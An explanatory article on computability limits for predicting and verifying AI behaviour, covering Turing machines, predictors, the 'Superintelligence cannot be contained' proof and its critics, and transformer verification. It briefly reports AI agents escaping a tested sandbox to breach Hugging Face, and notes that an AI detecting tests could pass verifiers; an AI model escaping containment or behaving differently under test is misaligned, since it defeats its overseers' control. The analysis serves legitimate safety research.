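# Computability and the prediction of AI behaviour: what computable predictors can and cannot do, and how close machine learning comes

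## What it means to predict a machine, and what a computable function is

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which questions a step-by-step procedure can answer. It dates from the 1930s, before electronic computers, and its best-known results show that no such procedure can answer certain questions, however long it runs. AI systems are programs running on computers, so these results also limit what anyone can predict about AI. How much they rule out depends on what one wants to predict and what information one has.

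### Programs and Turing machines

A program is a finite list of exact instructions. To prove something about all programs, one needs a definition of a program that does not depend on any programming language. Alan Turing gave one in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). His machine has a paper tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. At any moment the machine scans one square and is in one of a finite number of internal states. The state and the scanned symbol together determine which symbol the machine prints, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next.

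The entry *Turing Machines* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a machine with just two states. In the first state it prints 0, moves right and switches to the second, where it prints 1, moves right and switches back. On a blank tape, it prints 0101... forever. Another machine in the entry adds two numbers. It represents a number n as a row of n + 1 ones, so 3 + 4 starts as four ones, a gap and five ones. The machine erases a 1 at the left end, fills the gap with a 1, and erases one more from the left. This leaves eight ones, which represent 7.

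The definition assumes unlimited tape and unlimited time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some functions that are computable in this sense would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. A proof that a computable predictor exists may therefore be of no practical use, but a proof that none exists means that no computer built on the usual pattern could make the prediction.

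Turing also noticed that a machine's table of instructions is finite, so it can serve as input to another machine. He coded each table as a whole number. His own machine for 010101..., which has four states because it leaves alternate squares free for rough notes, became 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. He then constructed the universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine and prints the same sequence. At each step it looks up the instruction that matches the other machine's current state and symbol, and writes out the resulting situation. Ordinary computers work on the same principle. This matters for prediction because one program can take another as data, so it makes sense to ask what programs can compute about programs.

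### Total and partial functions

A function is computable if some program can work out its values. A program that squares whole numbers finishes on every input, so the function it computes is *total*. Another program might search for a whole number whose square is n by trying 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. It returns 3 when n is 9 but runs for ever when n is 10, so its function is *partial*, meaning that it has no value for some inputs. A programmer can fix this program by stopping the search once the squares exceed n, but no general method can fix every such program. This is because no program can determine in every case whether a program will run for ever, which is the halting problem, discussed in the next section.

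We cannot avoid the difficulty by listing only the programs that always answer, because no program can list all of them without including others. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg gives the standard proof in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026). Suppose a program could list all the total computable functions as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Define a function g by g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. It is total and computable, since one can find the nth function on the list, run it on n and add one. But g differs from each function fₙ at n, so it is missing from the list, which was supposed to be complete. The argument fails if the list includes partial functions, because fₙ(n) may then have no value, in which case g(n) has none either. A program can in fact list all programs, including those that sometimes run for ever. But a usable predictor has to answer every time, so the lack of a list of just the programs that always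 answer causes considerable trouble for the theory of prediction.

A family of yes-or-no questions is *decidable* if a single program answers all of them correctly. For example, "Is n a prime number?" is decidable because a program can check whether any number from 2 to n − 1 divides n. A single question is always trivially decidable. If the question is whether a particular machine ever prints a 0, then either the program that always outputs "yes" or the program that always outputs "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which.

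### The Church–Turing thesis

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything that an effective method can. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions for a method to be effective: it consists of finitely many exact instructions; it produces its result in a finite number of steps; a person could carry it out with paper and pencil; and doing so takes no insight or ingenuity. The thesis is also named after the American logician Alonzo Church because he independently proposed a definition in 1936, the same year as Turing. Church's definition used repeated substitution and turned out to pick out the same functions as Turing's.

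That agreement is part of the evidence. Logicians have since proposed many other definitions of effective calculation, some very unlike each other, and all have proved equivalent to Turing's. The logician Georg Kreisel was not convinced, and asked what ruled out a systematic error shared by all of them. His worry has a precedent in the primitive recursive functions, a narrower class that looked like a possible candidate for the definition in the 1920s, until Wilhelm Ackermann described a function outside it that a person could clearly calculate.

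Turing based his own argument on the limits of a human clerk doing sums, not on agreement between definitions. The clerk can distinguish only finitely many symbols, can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance, and has only finitely many states of mind that matter to the calculation. Turing then showed that a Turing machine can do the work of any such clerk. Kurt Gödel admired the analysis but doubted the premise about states of mind, arguing that the mind keeps developing as one uses it. Turing did not regard the argument as a mathematical proof, and he later called a closely related thesis "something between a theorem and a definition". The case for Turing's conclusion still seems strong, and logicians generally accept it.

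The thesis concerns calculation by rule. Turing's student Robin Gandy distinguished it from the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any *machine* can. That second claim is false if it covers machines that exist only on paper. A machine that took half as long over each step as over the one before would complete infinitely many steps in twice the time of its first, and could solve the halting problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is an open question whether a Turing machine can simulate every real, finite physical system to any desired accuracy, and physical randomness is one of the points in dispute. The question is less pressing for software, because digital computers do nothing that a Turing machine could not. But a simulation of an AI system needs the same inputs as the system itself, including its users' messages and any random numbers from a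 physical source.

### More sequences than programs

Every program is a finite text. One can put all of them in order, shortest first and alphabetically within each length, so that there is a 1st program, a 2nd, a 3rd and so on. Mathematicians call a collection *countable* when such a list can include every member. The infinite sequences of 0s and 1s are not countable, as Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows. Suppose someone offers a complete list, which begins:

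- 0101...
- 1111...
- 0010...
- 1000...

The digits on the diagonal (the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on) begin 0, 1, 1, 0. Changing each one gives 1, 0, 0, 1. Continuing this way produces a sequence that differs from the nth sequence on the list at the nth digit, so it is not on the list.

A sequence is *computable* if some program, given any n, returns the nth digit. Each program computes at most one sequence, so there are only countably many computable sequences, and most infinite sequences are not computable. An infinite sequence of fair coin tosses is computable with probability zero. Every finite sequence is computable, because a program can contain the whole sequence and print it.

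The computable sequences are countable, so they can be listed, and Cantor's construction produces a sequence missing from the list by changing the nth digit of the nth sequence for every n. This new sequence is well defined, but no program computes it. If one did, the sequence would be both on the list and missing from it. Turing explained that a program carrying out the construction would have to determine which machines go on printing digits for ever, and no general process can do that.

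### Predictors and how to score them

Sterkenburg defines a *predictor* as a function that takes any finite sequence of past symbols and returns probabilities for the next one. A predictor is computable if some program can calculate its probabilities. One simple example always gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each, and another always gives 1 a probability of 3/4. A third, Laplace's rule of succession, learns from the past. If k of the first n symbols were 1s, it gives the next 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 3/5 after the sequence 110.

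A *measure* assigns probabilities to whole sequences. It gives the empty sequence probability 1, and the probability of any finite sequence must equal the sum of the probabilities of its two one-symbol extensions. For example, a coin that lands 1 three times in four gives 110 a probability of 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 9/64, which is the sum of 27/256 for 1101 and 9/256 for 1100. The measure is *computable* if a program can calculate all these probabilities to any desired precision. It would not be computable if the coin's bias were an uncomputable number. Dividing 27/256 by 9/64 gives 3/4, the probability of a 1 after 110. Any measure can be turned into a predictor by dividing in this way, and multiplying a predictor's successive probabilities gives a measure. A sequence that follows a fixed rule is a special case in which the measure assigns all the probability to that one sequence.

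Predictors can be compared by their *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to the symbol that came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, a probability of 1/4 gives 2 bits, and a probability of zero gives an infinite loss. The losses over a sequence add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to the whole sequence.

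| Predictor | Probability of 1101 | Loss on 1101 (bits) | Loss on 0000 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | 1/16 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Always 3/4 for a 1 | 27/256 | 3.25 | 8.00 |
| Laplace's rule | 1/20 | 4.32 | 2.32 |

No predictor in the table is best on both sequences, so the theory mostly compares predictors. The *regret* of one predictor relative to another is the extra loss it incurs on the same data. Relative to Laplace's rule, the predictor that expects mostly 1s has a regret of 5.68 bits on 0000 and about −1.1 bits on 1101.

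Regret is calculated on the symbols that actually came. *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the corresponding average, the extra log loss one should expect from predicting with one distribution when another is true. Suppose a coin lands 1 with probability 3/4 and someone predicts it with probabilities of 1/2. The divergence is 3/4 × log₂(3/2) + 1/4 × log₂(1/2), or about 0.19 bits per toss, which is about 19 bits over a hundred tosses. Predicting with the true probabilities reduces the divergence to zero, but the average loss is still about 0.81 bits per toss because the coin is partly random.

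The last basic quantity, the *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string, involves no probabilities. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string. A million digits of 0101... need little more than the instruction "print 01 500000 times", which is 21 characters, or 168 bits at 8 bits a character. Most strings can't be shortened like this, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one in 1,024 strings of a million binary digits have a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string. A string's complexity depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, since a program in one language can include an interpreter for another. Sterkenburg warns that this constant is not harmless. The difference between two given languages matters less and less as strings grow longer, but for any particular string, one can choose languages that make the difference as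 large as one likes.

### From the code or from the outputs

"Predicting a program" can mean using its code to work out what it will do, or using its past outputs to work out what comes next. Another of Turing's example machines prints 001011011101111..., in which each block of 1s is one longer than the last. Anyone with the machine's table of instructions can find the millionth digit by carrying them out. An observer who has seen only the first ten digits, 0010110111, can't tell whether the blocks will keep growing or the same ten digits will repeat for ever. The eleventh digit is 0 either way, but the twelfth is 1 if the blocks grow and 0 if the digits repeat. However many digits the observer sees, infinitely many programs will still fit them.

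So the observer has too little evidence. The person with the code has all the evidence except future inputs, but getting an answer from it is difficult. Running the program gives the next output only if there is one, and if the program has printed nothing for a while, waiting does not reveal whether it will ever print again. Running it also does not show what it will *never* do. Even when simulation works, it may take as long as the program itself, which is too slow for a forecast.

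Neither task is always easier. For example, a program might test an unproved conjecture on each whole number in turn, printing 0 if the conjecture holds for that number and 1 if it fails. An observer who predicts 0 every time may never make a mistake, but a mathematician who has the code and must say whether it will ever print a 1 has to settle the conjecture.

### The four parts of a claim of unpredictability

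A claim that something is unpredictable is incomplete unless it specifies the target, the class of predictors, the information they receive and the standard of success. *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* (2014) specifies all four for an experiment whose outcome is 0 or 1. The predictor is a computable function that halts on every input and outputs 0, 1 or "prediction withheld". A fixed device, the extractor, selects the finite amount of information the predictor receives about the experiment, and the predictor must not disturb the experiment. To succeed, it must make no wrong predictions in a run of trials. A later paper, *A Non-Probabilistic Model of Relativised Predictability in Physics* (2015), lets the set of available extractors vary, so the same event may be predictable for an agent with good instruments but not for one without them.

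A predictor can target just one aspect of a system's behaviour. A fair coin's next toss is unpredictable, but the proportion of heads in 10,000 tosses will lie between 49 and 51 per cent about 95 times in 100. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes predicting whether an AI system will perform well or safely rather than predicting its full behaviour, since generative models are largely meant to produce novel output. It gives the example of six imaginary self-driving systems that each succeed 62.5 per cent of the time on average. For one of them, a simple function of how winding the road is predicts success quite well. For two others, the successes follow no simple pattern, if they follow any. A passenger who wants to know whether today's journey will succeed is therefore much better off with the first of these systems.

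Whether a sequence can be predicted depends on the class of predictors. Laplace's rule does badly on the very regular sequence 0101... because it counts symbols and ignores their order. Its probabilities settle near 1/2, and its loss stays near 1 bit per symbol. A rule that looks at the previous symbol can predict the sequence perfectly. Saying that each predictor in a class fails on *some* sequence is also different from saying that they all fail on the same one. No computable sequence makes every computable predictor fail, because one of those predictors contains the program that generates the sequence.

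In practice, predictors often use information other than the machine's code or past outputs. In one example from *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, a content filter uses the user's prompt and safety scores for the model's earlier responses to similar prompts. In another, a company planning a new language model knows only the amount of computation, the quantity of text and the number of parameters, because the model does not exist yet.

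Standards of success vary just as widely. In the physics papers, a prediction must give the exact outcome, and *A Non-Probabilistic Model of Relativised Predictability in Physics* explicitly excludes statistical predictions, such as those made about dice. Giving heads a probability of 1/2 on each toss of a fair coin therefore doesn't count as a prediction by that standard, although it is the best possible forecast as measured by KL divergence. Other results require only success in the limit. Sterkenburg calls a predictor reliable for a measure if its probabilities converge, with probability 1, to the true ones. Convergence alone doesn't limit how long the predictor can be wrong, so it guarantees nothing about the next thousand symbols.

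## Deciding from its code whether an AI will do harm: the 2021 containment proof and its critics

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) proved in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that no harm decider can exist. A harm decider would be a program that takes any AI system and any input, always finishes, and always answers correctly whether running the system on that input will harm people. A developer with an AI system's complete code could use one to check for harm before running the system. In the abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021, the researchers call total containment of a superintelligence impossible in principle. Many writers of popular summaries took this to mean that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences, according to *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a reply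 from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

The central proof is a few lines long and correct. Critics dispute what it implies for the AI systems people build.

### Why no program can decide halting

The proof relies on the halting problem: given a program and an input, does the program eventually stop, or does it run for ever? Suppose someone has written a halting decider H, which always finishes and always answers this correctly. The text of a program is itself a possible input, so H can tell us whether a program P halts when its input is P's own text. Now write a program G that takes any program text P and does the following:

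1. Run H to find out whether P halts on P.
2. If the answer is that it halts, go into an endless loop.
3. If the answer is that it runs for ever, stop.

If H exists, G is an ordinary program that adds only a loop to H. Suppose G runs on its own text. If H outputs that G halts on G, G enters the loop and never stops. If H outputs that G runs for ever, G stops. H is wrong in both cases, so it is not a halting decider, and the same construction works against every other candidate. This is Cantor's diagonal argument again, since G differs by design from each program P on the input P.

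Turing's own 1936 version was about whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, as Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*. Random guessing does not solve the problem either. Pérez-Acle (2026) shows in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that one could turn any randomised decider that is right with probability at least 2/3 on every program into an ordinary decider that is always right.

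If a program halts, anyone can confirm this by running it for long enough, so the halting problem is difficult only because some programs run for ever.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues deliberately make harm easier to decide by assuming that it has been defined exactly and that the programming language has one explicit instruction that harms humans and takes finite time. They then describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes a machine T and an input I, runs T on I in isolation from the outside world, and then executes the harmful instruction. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if T halts on I. A harm decider applied to HaltHarm would decide whether T halts on I for every T and I, which no program can do.

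To apply this theorem to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and that its input, the state of the world, may include anything such a machine could run. They require a control strategy to stop the AI when there is reason to predict harm and to let it act when there is none, so a box that blocks every action does not count as containment. They conclude that no program can solve the containment problem.

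That conclusion is less secure than the theorem. HaltHarm runs any program it receives and also does harm as soon as the program ends. A universal machine with no means of harming anyone can run all the same programs, and the correct answer for it is always "no harm". But if a particular system would run any code it received and then do harm, no general method could predict harm even for that one system, because its inputs could encode every case of the halting problem.

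### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a general result of this kind. If some partial computable functions have a property and others lack it, no program can take the text of an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether the function that text computes has the property. "Returns 0 on input 5" is one such property, and "gives an answer on every input" is another.

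*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the full proof, which resembles the HaltHarm argument. A program that loops on every input computes the function that is undefined everywhere. Suppose this function lacks the property, and let Q be a program whose function has it. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that takes an input y, runs T on I, and then runs Q on y. If T halts on I, the new program computes the same function as Q and so has the property. Otherwise it loops on every input and lacks the property. A decider for the property would therefore solve the halting problem. If the function that is undefined everywhere has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property, since reversing the answers of a decider for one gives a decider for the other.

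Alfonseca and colleagues state Rice's theorem too broadly when they apply it to any non-trivial property of a Turing machine. The theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes. Having exactly ten states, for example, is a non-trivial property that one can check by counting. Harm may also depend on what a program does along the way, but the HaltHarm proof covers that directly, without Rice's theorem. Pérez-Acle extends the result to any rule based on programs' visible actions, provided that it permits some programs and forbids others. His proof uses a program that runs for ever without doing anything visible. If the rule permits this program, he takes a forbidden program and makes it run T on I, without visible effect, before it does anything else. The combined program breaks the rule exactly when T halts on I.

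### The order of the quantifiers

These theorems show that for every decider there is some program on which it fails. No single program makes every decider fail. Whether a particular program will do harm on a particular input has a yes-or-no answer, so either a decider that always says yes or one that always says no will get it right. For any finite list of such questions, some decider contains a table of all the right answers. Undecidability arises only when a single decider has to handle infinitely many cases.

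A correct answer is of little use if nobody can tell that it is correct. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. He ran it for a million steps, covering every even number up to 2,000,004, and it never performed the forbidden action. Mathematicians know of no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but neither result settles whether the program is safe.

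The program on which a decider fails depends on the decider, and one can construct it. Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper whose rulebook certifies a program as safe only on finite evidence that a machine can check. The rulebook is *sound* if it never certifies a harmful program. He writes a program q that contains its own text, searches for a certificate of its own safety, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound rulebook can never certify q, so q searches for ever and does no harm. Anyone who trusts the rulebook can see from this argument that q is safe. They can add q to the rulebook as a special case, but there is then another safe program that the enlarged rulebook cannot certify. These programs are not very long. For each of four simple certifiers, Pérez-Acle built a q that was between 938 and 949 characters longer than the certifier.

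Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches a similar result using Kolmogorov complexity. Any fixed sound verifier fails to certify some compliant systems once their complexity passes a threshold. High complexity alone does not prevent certification, because a very long program full of random text is easy to certify if it plainly contains no harmful instruction. Hasan suggests supplying a proof with each system. The result does not rule this out, because a system that one verifier cannot certify may still be certified by another.

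### Confirming harm and confirming safety

A harm decider's answer is easier to confirm when the program is harmful than when it is safe. If a program performs a forbidden action after 5,000 steps, anyone given that number can confirm the harm by running the program for that long. Safety is a claim about every step, so no record of a run can establish it. A proof sometimes can, but no sound method of proof works for every safe program. Logicians write Σ₁ for statements that some checkable example exists and Π₁ for statements that every case passes a check, which explains Kang and Kim's title.

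Some rules are harder to check because finite evidence cannot, in general, confirm either a violation or compliance. Suppose a program receives a secret, 0 or 1, and must publish the same report in either case. If the run with one secret has published a line and the run with the other has not, the program may be leaking the secret, or the second run may just be slow. Pérez-Acle proves the same limit for the rule that a program must eventually answer every request.

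Kang and Kim consider a statistical model that proposes attacks on a program and a checker that tries each one. Every successful attack the checker reports is real. But if the search has a limit and ends by declaring the program safe, it will be wrong about infinitely many unsafe programs. This holds however good the model is, as long as a program can compute its proposals. A better model finds more of the existing attacks within a given search limit. Their practical example is the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had tested and validated the agents' isolated environment, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown vulnerabilities.

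### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

CSER's main reply is that the lack of a general procedure does not rule out proofs about particular programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, and engineers have formally verified software as large as an operating system. Mathematicians have also determined whether each five-state, two-symbol Turing machine halts when started on a blank tape. In the forum discussion *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much*, one commenter cites Coq and Idris, programming languages whose type-checkers can guarantee that a program they accept will halt.

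Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They say formal verification is available only for highly restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling, and argue that a machine that takes the whole state of the world as input could not be restricted in this way. CSER answers that an AI could be designed not to run arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want to solve are not arbitrary, and a useful system would choose procedures that are likely to finish and to help. People can also carry out any program with pencil and paper, but that does not make them unpredictable in principle.

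This is a good answer to the claim that generality alone makes behaviour undecidable. A system able to run any program might only ever run harmless ones, and it might be possible to prove that. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues made the claim as recently as 2026, arguing in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave undecidably.

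CSER's reply is less reassuring now that AI agents routinely write programs and submit them for execution, which is the situation Pérez-Acle models. Their code may be far from arbitrary, but a gatekeeper can't assume that all of it is easy to check. CSER also did not claim that AI would be predictable in practice, and it regarded the unintended consequences of complex programs as a great potential source of risk.

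### Traits that depend on how a program works

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits, while the traits we care about in AI are probably syntactic. He defines a *trait* as any set of Turing machines. A trait is *semantic* if machines that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it, and *syntactic* otherwise.

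Fox's argument about containment uses a machine that computes a harmless function but first writes a secret on its tape and then erases it. Anyone watching the tape learns the secret, although the final output never contains it. So two machines may compute the same function even though only one is contained. Intelligence and morality can also depend on speed. Fox suggests that people would have been less inclined to call ChatGPT intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question, and that a self-driving bus is not behaving morally if it takes too long to decide what to do in an emergency. Any machine can be made slower by adding useless loops without changing its function, so a trait that requires speed is syntactic. Fox concludes that whether intelligence, containment or morality is decidable remains an open question.

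Fox is right that Rice's theorem does not settle these questions, but this is far from showing that a decider might exist. As he points out, syntactic traits can be undecidable too, and he proves this for traits that include every machine computing some function and only finitely many other machines. The HaltHarm method also seems to work on his own examples. A program can run T on I, using a code in which the secret can never appear by accident, and then write the secret on its tape and erase it. This program leaks the secret if and only if T halts on I. For speed, a program can run T on I for n steps when its input has length n, then stop if T has not halted and loop forever if it has. This program is fast on every input if and only if T never halts on I. A definition of "contained" or "moral" could avoid such constructions only by excluding many programs because of how they are written,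 whether or not they would do anything wrong.

### Building AI from parts that halt

Excluding programs in this way may be a sensible policy. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI and propose building only AIs that come with a guarantee. They start with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, together with operations that provably preserve it. Every system built from these in finitely many steps then has the property too, and there are infinitely many such systems.

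Each layer of a neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, so any finite stack of layers always halts, which suits this approach well. If the input is L bits long, one can in principle run the network on all 2^L inputs and pass each result to a "judge", a program that approves or rejects an output given the input. It takes less computation to run the judge during use and replace any output it rejects with a default one that it accepts. Every output then passes, though the system may be less accurate.

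The paper's title claims more than this. If a program always halts, the question is decidable when there are only finitely many possible inputs, as in Melo and colleagues' example. If inputs can be any length, a program may always halt and still be impossible to check. For example, a program could take a number n, run T on I for n steps, and give a good answer if T is still running and a bad one if it has halted. This program always finishes, but its answers are all good exactly when T never halts on I.

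The filter avoids this difficulty because it checks one output at a time, but it needs a judge that recognises harm. In their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues leave the judge's definition aside as a separate problem. A judge that looks at single outputs may also approve each step of a plan that is harmful as a whole. Melo and colleagues do not claim to have solved alignment, and they say that halting does not guarantee it.

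### Finite hardware and self-modification

In a 2026 preprint, Gumbau Mezquita criticises this proposal and draws the much broader conclusion that no system can be both truly general and certifiably safe over time. Each of the preprint's three main arguments depends on an assumption that real systems need not satisfy.

Gumbau Mezquita agrees that an exhaustive search can decide whether any fixed finite system is safe. But he wants a guarantee that holds for all finite configurations, since a system that modifies itself might turn into any of them. He uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. The proof uses a statement that describes a halting run of T. Because a halting run is finite, some finite structure satisfies the statement exactly if T halts. Such a run can be any length, so the theorem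 concerns structures of every possible size. Any physical limit on memory, however generous, leaves only finitely many configurations and makes the question decidable again. It may still be hopelessly slow to answer, and Gumbau Mezquita adds that the worst cases are intractable even for one fixed structure.

The argument about self-modification represents each change as a rule that turns one program into the next. Gumbau Mezquita shows that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for an arbitrary program whether the change will preserve its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. One condition is that the rule must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Another is that it must treat all programs computing the same function alike, whereas a real system would modify its code or its numerical parameters. A system that changed itself only after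 proving the new version safe would not meet the first condition if its proofs were sound.

He infers from this that one can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. This does not follow, because a particular program can have a certificate even if no algorithm works for all programs. Suppose version 1 of a program prints 1 and stops, version 2 prints 2 and stops, and so on. The behaviour changes with every version, but it is easy to prove that they are all harmless.

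Finally, Gumbau Mezquita considers verifiers that check a system's behaviour on only a finite set of inputs at each stage. A system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on the rest will pass every time. This is a serious problem for testing, and it would apply to an AI that could detect when it was being tested. He extends the argument to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many behaviours. But a verifier that reads the code does not have to inspect them one by one. If a program contains no instruction that could do harm and no way of obtaining one, reading the code once is enough to show that the program is harmless on every input.

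### Limited memory and limited time

Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem in its original form does not apply to them. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it receives no new input, it will repeat itself forever once it returns to an earlier state. After 2^m steps it has therefore done everything it will ever do, so one can decide whether it is safe by observing it for that long.

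This does not help in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory (8,192 bits) has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. A computer that had checked 10¹⁸ states every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶ of them. Many programs can be decided much sooner, but Pérez-Acle shows that no checker can be both quick and right every time. For some programs, checking 2^m steps of behaviour takes on the order of 2^m steps. The checker also needs at least roughly as much memory as the programs it checks. Melo and colleagues conclude that, in practice, checking every computer would require a larger computer, which a still larger one would then have to check.

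A similar result holds for programs with a time limit. Suppose a program may run for at most T steps, and a checker has to decide whether it will do something forbidden within that time. Running the program for T steps gives the answer. To show that no checker can always be much faster, Pérez-Acle writes a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. If the checker reports "safe" with enough time left, the program performs the forbidden action. If it reports "unsafe", the program does nothing. The checker can avoid the mistake only by using about as much time as the program has. The same method of contradicting the prediction also produces sequences that defeat a learner.

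Pérez-Acle tried this with eight checkers and eight time limits between 8 and 1,024 steps. One checker simulated half the allowed time, so with a limit of 1,024 it took 513 steps, and the program written against it performed the forbidden action at step 515. Only the checker that simulated the full time was right about the programs written against it. The other seven, including checkers that searched the code for the forbidden instruction or flipped a coin, were wrong every time.

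Ordinary programs are much easier to judge. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which only 1.6 per cent were unsafe. A test of 8 steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but a test of 128 steps missed none at any length. This shows that the worst cases are rare among random programs. We can infer little from this about code from an AI system, which is not random, and even less about code that someone has written to pass the test.

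A checker can also reject any program whose safety it cannot decide. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small language, and certified 98.2 per cent of them as safe using methods that never made a false claim. The operating-system component that checks eBPF programs, which are small extensions to the kernel, similarly admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones.

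### Transformers and agents

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. They take a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and calculate probabilities for the next one. Each pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so it always halts. To write a longer text, the system adds a token to the sequence and runs the model again. The model may never produce the token that marks the end, so deployed systems also stop after a fixed number of steps. But as Melo and colleagues point out, an agent runs the model inside a further loop, which may have no limit.

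Whether such systems are as powerful as Turing machines depends on which of their resources are allowed to grow. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a fixed transformer with finite numerical precision is not Turing-complete, meaning that it cannot carry out every computation a Turing machine can. An agent that combines such transformers with a memory and simple tools is Turing-complete. Other papers call transformers Turing-complete, but they do not contradict this result because they make different assumptions. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) multiplies the attention scores, which determine how much weight each token receives, by the logarithm of the input length, so that the model can still pick out single positions however long the input is. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) keeps the number of bits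 in the model constant but lets the amount of text it can attend to grow with the memory of the machine it simulates. A deployed model with a fixed context window and a limit on its output is a finite machine, while an agent that can keep writing to external files comes much closer to a Turing machine.

Even a model that always halts can be hard to verify, because one has to consider all its inputs. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformers that accept or reject sequences, and ask whether a given transformer accepts any input. If accepting represents an unwanted response, the question is whether any input can trigger it. Testing one input is easy, but when inputs can be of any length, no program can answer the question for every transformer in the idealised class they consider. They prove this by constructing transformers that accept only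 descriptions of correct solutions to a tiling puzzle, and no program can decide for every such puzzle whether it has a solution.

| Transformers considered | Can a program decide whether any input triggers a given response? |
|---|---|
| Idealised, inputs of any length | No |
| The same, with precision growing as the logarithm of the input length | No |
| Limit on the length of the input | Yes, but the problem is NP-complete or harder |
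| Numbers of fixed width, inputs of any length | Yes, but the problem is NEXPTIME-hard |

NP-complete problems have solutions that are quick to check, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding them. NEXPTIME-hard problems are harder and take exponential time in the worst case. Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete if one measures running time relative to the limit on input length. If one writes that limit in binary, so that a short number can stand for a very long input, the problem becomes NEXPTIME-complete.

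The exact difficulty depends on how one defines a transformer. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove that for transformers with fixed precision, it is EXPSPACE-complete to decide whether a transformer accepts any input at all, or whether two transformers accept the same inputs. In the worst case, both problems require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer, because a small transformer can describe a very complicated set of inputs. The smallest equivalent recurrent network, an older type that reads its input one token at a time, may be exponentially larger.

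Practical verifiers avoid the worst case by giving up completeness. They take a range of inputs and calculate bounds on the network's outputs, layer by layer. If the bounds exclude the unwanted output, no input in the range can produce it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. According to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), such tools are now practical for feedforward networks, in which information passes from one layer to the next. Transformers remain harder because of softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights adding up to one. The paper improves the bounds by calculating the exact minimum of a weighted sum of these weights when each score can vary independently within a known interval. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) says researchers have so far addressed transformer verification only sparingly.

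All these methods also need a precise statement of the property to prove. In an example from Sälzer and colleagues, a transformer should accept an input only if certain keywords in it are always followed by a permitted value. This is easy to express as a formula. Nobody has a comparable formula for "harms humans", and Alfonseca and colleagues assumed one for the sake of their proof.

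## Settling the behaviour of every five-state Turing machine

No program can decide for every program whether it halts, but only because there are infinitely many programs. If we limit their size, finitely many remain, and it makes sense to try to work out whether each one halts. Mathematicians have been doing this with small Turing machines since the 1960s. In 2024 an online group, most of whose members have no academic post, finished the five-state machines, so we now know which of them halt when started on a blank tape. The six-state machines have not all been settled, and whether one of them halts depends on an arithmetic problem that can be stated in a few lines.

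### The busy beaver function

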